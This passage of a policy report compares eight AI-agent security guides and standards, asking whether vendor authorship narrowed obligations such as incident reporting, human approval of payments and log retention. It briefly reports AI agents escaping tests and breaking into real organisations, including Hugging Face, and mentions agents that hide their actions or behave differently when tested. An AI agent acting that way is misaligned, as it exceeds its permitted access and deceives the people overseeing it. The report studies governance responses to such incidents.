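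## Which obligations appear only where vendors did not write the text

Comparing the texts of standards gives better evidence of whether companies narrowed one than counting committee seats, which can't show this. The comparison has to account for other differences between the texts, such as their purpose and the law of the country.

### The eight cases side by side

The table compares one text from each case, including SAFE, the vendor alliances' most demanding proposal, and NIST's October practices on agent incidents. "Yes" means the text contains the obligation, even if only as advice. "Unconfirmed" means public information doesn't show whether it does. A dagger (†) marks texts whose entries are based on published descriptions, so a "no" could be wrong if those descriptions omit a clause.

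| | SAFE† | OWASP agent list† | AIIA guide | TC260 final guide† | NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Six agencies' guide | ETSI standard | JTC 21 cybersecurity draft† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Aug 2026 | Dec 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 | May 2026 | Dec 2025 | May 2026 |
| Authors | Vendors | Volunteers, many employed by vendors | CAICT and seven companies | Unconfirmed | Three US agencies | Six agencies | Committee with vendor members, using a British government text | Experts, many from companies |
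| Funding | Mostly companies | OWASP and sponsors | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Public | Public | Public for the British text, otherwise unconfirmed | Participants' employers, some EU grants |
| Approval | None reported | The project itself | AIIA | TC260's secretariat | The agencies | The agencies | National standards bodies | Pending |
| Legal force | Would bind members | None | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Presumption of compliance, if cited |
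| Verbs | Firm, with deadlines | Commands | Firm, but with a free choice of controls | Unconfirmed | Recommendations | Commands offered as recommendations | 49 "shall", 23 "should" | Unconfirmed |
| Who bears the duties | Members | Mostly builders and deployers | Providers (30 items), deployers (22) | Deployers | Developers and evaluators | Developers, vendors and operators | Developers and operators | Providers |
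| External verification | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unconfirmed |
| Incident reporting | Partly | No | Partly | Unconfirmed | Yes | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Limits on use | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | Partly | Unconfirmed |
| A way to stop the agent | No | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
| Help for people harmed | Partly | No | No | Unconfirmed | Partly | No | Partly | Unconfirmed |

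Only public agencies wrote texts with a full "yes" for external verification, incident reporting or limits on use, as the narrowing hypothesis predicts. But neither of their texts has all three. The six agencies' text doesn't ask organisations to report incidents, and the October practices set no limit on the tasks an agent may do.

Some of the "partly" entries are close to "no". SAFE members would report to their own alliance rather than to an authority, and AIIA's reporting duty covers only flaws in the software. On limits, ETSI requires organisations deciding whether to create an AI system to document the need it would meet and its security risks. It also recommends telling users which uses the supplier prohibits, but it doesn't prohibit any uses itself.

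No text fully covers help for those harmed by an agent. SAFE members would notify organisations that their agents had affected, and the October practices give outsiders a channel to report harm to the developer. ETSI recommends supporting people after a security incident and writing the process into contracts with end users, but a shop whose website an escaped agent broke into would have no such contract.

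### Human approval before a risky payment

Suppose a wholesaler's agent is about to pay €40,000 to a supplier it has never paid before. SAFE applies only after something has gone wrong, so the comparison includes the China Mobile employees' draft as a second vendor text. The texts would handle this payment as follows.

| Text | Before the payment | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Nothing | Nobody |
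| China Mobile employees' draft | A test has shown that the agent hands large transfers to a person | The evaluator |
| OWASP agent list | Someone or something approves each action | Not specified |
| AIIA guide | A named person confirms the transfer | The provider builds the step, the deployer decides when it applies |
| TC260 | Unconfirmed for the final guide; a proposed data standard has two people verify high-impact operations "where necessary" | Unconfirmed |
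| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Unconfirmed; the known controls are mainly automatic limits and shutdown | The developer |
| Six agencies' guide | Several agents check the payment, then a person approves it | The designer or operator sets the rule |
| ETSI standard | The system should allow human oversight, but no approval is necessary | The developer, the operator or both |
| JTC 21 cybersecurity draft | Unconfirmed; a separate standard should cover human oversight | Unconfirmed |

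The strictness of these rules doesn't correspond to who wrote them. OWASP's volunteers, many of whom work for vendors, wrote the broadest rule. ETSI's rule is among the weakest, but the British government wrote it and ETSI's members left it unchanged.

AIIA and the six agencies would both have a person approve the payment. AIIA is more exact about the approver. It has the deployer name someone for each level of risk, set a date when that person's authority expires, and keep the approval traceable. The six agencies cover more situations, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want systems set up so that an agent in an uncertain situation stops and asks a person. AIIA relies on a list of high-risk actions, so if the wholesaler listed only transfers above €50,000, this payment might go through without approval.

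The duty also falls on different parties. AIIA divides it fairly clearly between provider and deployer, and the deployer has to check that the provider's confirmation step works. ETSI addresses its oversight provision to "Developers and/or System Operators", so each could expect the other to do the work. The UK government had used the same words in its Code.

Guidance can place a duty on a weaker party even when no vendor helped write it. The six agencies wrote for organisations, where a colleague can approve an agent's actions. In August, ASD's ACSC similarly told individuals to keep a person involved to review and approve what an agent does. At home that person is usually the user, who may know very little about what the agent could break.

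### Exclusive and shared obligations

A few obligations appear only in independently authored texts, as far as public information shows:

- notifying the government when an agent causes a serious incident by acting without instructions (October practices)
- using agents of any kind only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (six agencies)
- having people, and not only other AI systems, test an agent's controls before use (October practices)
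- describing tools to agents without persuasive language (six agencies)

The list is short partly because vendors took part in texts with similar obligations. It excludes outside audits because six AI companies agreed to them in the White House accord. It also excludes asking whether a task needs AI at all, because TC260's January draft includes that step and six technology companies were among its drafting units. Singapore's study of OpenClaw, which also drew on companies' experience, recommends limits on how people use the open-source version, but not on agents in general.

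Other obligations appear only where vendors took part:

- reporting an agent's misbehaviour within a fixed number of days and publishing a preliminary account (SAFE)
- sending software flaws to a named government database (AIIA)
- keeping logs for at least six months (AIIA and the China Mobile employees' draft)
- helping users withdraw an agent's access to other companies' services when they stop using it (AIIA)
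- making individual users directly responsible for the consequences of using an agent (AIIA)
- preparing immediate relief for people endangered in serious accidents, which TC260's January draft encourages but doesn't require

Only the clause on individual users clearly favours vendors. The first two create work and embarrassment for them, and relief without proof of fault could cost them a great deal.

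Keeping records is the only obligation common to all six texts whose contents are reasonably clear. SAFE members have to preserve prompts and tool calls, OWASP calls for signed logs, and the other four texts require or recommend logs or evidence. SAFE deals only with incidents, but the other five also call for limited access, some form of monitoring and preparation for failures. Security teams did all of this long before agents existed, which probably explains the agreement better than commercial interests do.

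### Did vendors cover fewer subjects?

The AIIA guide covers less of an agent's own conduct than the six agencies' guide does. It covers agents that misread their instructions, but not agents that hide what they did or behave differently during a test. It also doesn't discuss whether to use an agent at all.

The guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is narrower on other subjects, such as retiring an agent. The agencies divide their advice into design, development, deployment and operation, with no stage for retirement. They recommend credentials that expire, which would help with abandoned agents, but don't tell anyone to delete a retired agent's data or check that its old keys no longer work. AIIA covers all of this in detail.

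The agencies' guidance also contains no duty to warn customers about model changes, a gap Velida found in OWASP's guidelines too. ETSI requires operators to tell users before they update a model, and recommends that developers help operators evaluate the change, for example by giving them early access. Developers also have to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, which would probably include prompt injection, and operators have to pass the information on to users. These provisions came from the British Code, not from ETSI's vendors, but the vendors kept them.

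According to the main text of the AIIA guide, providers should prefer interfaces with a security certificate when sensitive data is involved. The checklist at the end shortens this to assessing the interface supplier's security and compliance, without mentioning certificates. A provider that used only the checklist would miss one of the guide's few references to an outside check. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter checklist, since they kept the sentence in the main text.

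Other drafts offer little evidence of this form of narrowing. ETSI's members kept all of the Code's numbered provisions, and TC260 widened its guide from OpenClaw-type agents to agents in general. The clearest case of a dropped subject was in NIST's 2024 risk profile, and a vendor wanted that subject restored.

### Did vendors weaken the verbs?

ETSI's members kept every "shall" and "should" in the British Code. A few requirements, such as human oversight, had already become weaker during the government's earlier consultation, when companies could comment.

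A shortage of skills is another possible reason, besides vendors' interests. DSIT reports in its consultation response that respondents doubted whether the market had enough skills to implement the Code. If few outsiders can test an AI system, a government may hesitate to require "external" testing even if no company objects to the cost.

The AIIA guide is a clearer example of soft wording, because it makes isolation depend on "actual need" and lets each party choose its own controls. But the six agencies qualify their advice too, asking organisations to consider alternatives to agents only "where possible". Their firmest sentence limits agents to low-risk tasks, but they give up nothing by writing it, since they have no agents to sell and can't punish anyone who ignores it.

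### Did vendors move duties to deployers?

The hypothesis that authorship shapes requirements has the most support here, though the evidence is mixed. OWASP leaves most of the work to whoever builds or runs an agent, while NIST, the NSA and CISA give most of it to the companies that develop capable agents. AIIA makes individual users responsible for consequences they often can't prevent. The British consultation also left operators with more to do.

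AIIA still gives providers more checklist items than deployers, and SAFE's members would put the duties on themselves. The British shift also happened while a government department was writing the text. However, DSIT (2025) acknowledges close collaboration with "a range of external stakeholders", so companies may have asked for the shift.

TC260's July guide is for deployers. The committee addressed providers in separate drafts, according to USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026), so the guide's focus does not indicate that the committee has narrowed its scope.

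### How much Chinese law explains

The AIIA guide fits the narrowing hypothesis least well. Seven companies helped write it, yet it tells providers to report their flaws to the state and sets a minimum period for keeping logs. Chinese law explains much of this, but not all.

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect in September 2021. A company that supplies such a product must report a flaw to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform within two days of learning of it. The AI database named in the AIIA guide is part of that platform. The guide therefore adds almost nothing for companies the rules already cover, and its deadline, "promptly", is looser than the legal one.

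The guide may go further than the law for companies that don't develop agents themselves. AIIA counts system integrators and authorised service companies as providers, along with developers, but a company that only hosts or installs someone else's agent may not legally be supplying a network product. The 2021 rules require network operators to fix flaws in their own systems, but the two-day reporting duty applies to product suppliers. If these companies follow the guide, the ministry should learn of some flaws that might not otherwise be reported.

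The same rules generally prohibit publishing a flaw before the supplier has a fix. This is probably why the China Mobile employees' draft bars evaluators from disclosing new flaws directly to the public, while SAFE favours publication. Without this legal background, the ban would look like a company's attempt to keep its failures secret.

The rules on logs are similar. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and AIIA names that law among the foundations of China's rules for agents. The law counts companies that provide services over a network as network operators, so a cloud company that hosts agents must also keep logs for six months. But the guide lists the six-month minimum only for deployers. It has providers configure logging and the storage period, but states no minimum for them. The law explains the six-month figure,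 but not why the guide applies it only to deployers.

The guide is probably stricter than the law for a person who runs OpenClaw on a laptop, because few home users would count as network operators. It is odd to ask a student, but not the company that hosts the student's agent, for six months of tamper-proof logs. The drafters may have assumed that the law already covered the company.

Other provisions that burden vendors have a less obvious legal explanation. Providers must keep high-risk tools off by default and be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Outside China, no general law required the Open Secure AI Alliance to propose publishing accounts of its members' failures. Its members had a strong practical reason, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, one of the drafters. So vendors will sometimes accept burdensome duties when they are the likely victims,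 which contradicts a simple version of the narrowing hypothesis.

### Purpose, date and other explanations

The documents differ greatly in purpose and audience. SAFE is a reporting scheme, so it would be strange to fault the vendors who wrote it for omitting a kill switch. OWASP writes for security staff, who can't force another company to allow inspections. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote for developers whose agents might escape from a test, so asking them to notify the government is much more natural than it would be in a guide for an accounting firm.

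Legal force could make requirements stronger or weaker. A voluntary text can ask for a lot because nobody has to comply, which gives companies less reason to resist. A binding text gives companies more reason to contest the wording, but it also needs precise duties that an authority can enforce. Six of the eight texts are voluntary or have no formal force. The other two, SAFE and the JTC 21 draft, were unfinished when last reported, so the table can't show how vendors behave when a text is about to bind them.

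A text's date explains whether it requires incident reporting at least as well as its authorship does. The NSA and CISA co-wrote both independent texts, neither of them with a vendor. Their May guide, written with four foreign partners, has no reporting duty, but their October practices, written with NIST, do have one. Between May and October, agents from several companies broke into real organisations. SAFE, the only vendor text with a broad reporting duty, also came after the break-in at Hugging Face. Every text in the table that is known to call for reports of an agent's own misbehaviour dates from August 2026 or later, regardless of who wrote it. The purpose of a text may also matter, because SAFE and the October practices are both about incidents.

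ETSI's text does not cover how agents choose tools, but that may only be because the drafters finished too early. Its provisions date from January 2025, ten months before the release of OpenClaw.

Finally, the texts borrow from one another. AIIA cites the industry ministry's "six dos and six don'ts", which had already recommended official updates, limited internet exposure and least privilege, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). When AIIA's guide repeats such advice, seven companies are accepting a state recommendation, so their agreement with officials isn't independent evidence that the advice is right.

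Governments also borrow from industry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include the British implementation guide, which Kainos wrote, in their reading list. They also cite OWASP's list for language-model applications, but warn that it concentrates on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

### What each comparison controls for

No pair of texts differs only in authorship. The table shows what the most useful pairs hold constant.

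| Comparison | The same | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA guide and official OpenClaw advice of 22 March | Software, country, legal force, period | Authors, some readers | AIIA is softer on isolation and sensitive data |
| British Code and ETSI standard | Starting text, purpose, audience, legal force | Who controlled the text | No clear narrowing |
| British draft and final Code | Author, purpose, legal force | Comments from companies and others | More "shall" provisions, more duties for operators |
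| TC260's draft and final guide | Committee, country, legal force | Time, comments | More agents covered |
| Six agencies' guide and October practices | No vendor authors, two shared agencies, legal force | Date, purpose, audience | Reporting added, no limit on tasks |
| AIIA guide and Singapore's OpenClaw study | Software, Tencent's involvement, legal force | National law, Tencent's role | Only AIIA holds individuals responsible for consequences |

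The first two pairs are the strongest because the advice in each covers the same software and came from the same country within about a month. The default settings and laws were therefore the same, and the news was much the same. Cui reports that the official guidance had separate recommendations for different readers, so the fairest comparison is between the advice for individuals.

Both texts address a student with one laptop. Under the official guidance, as summarised in ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage*, the student should keep private data out of OpenClaw. Under AIIA's guide, the student should decide which data the agent may use. The software, the law and the reader are the same, so AIIA's softer advice has to come from who wrote the guide or from what they wanted it to do. The two are hard to separate, because companies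 that want people to use their agents will also want a guide that helps people use them.

Even this pair doesn't isolate the companies' influence, because a state institute helped write the AIIA guide and one of the two bodies behind the official advice has company members.

Comparing the British Code with ETSI's standard controls for more differences, because the Code was turned into the standard. If ETSI's members had weakened or removed a provision, a line-by-line comparison would reveal it, and differences in purpose or national law could hardly explain the change. But this was an easy test for vendors to pass, because the UK government reports that 83% to 90% of respondents already supported each principle in the Code. The comparison shows that vendors left a negotiated text alone, but it doesn't show what they would have written themselves.

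The OpenClaw pair comes closer to answering that second question, because AIIA could decide what to include and chose softer advice on isolation and data.
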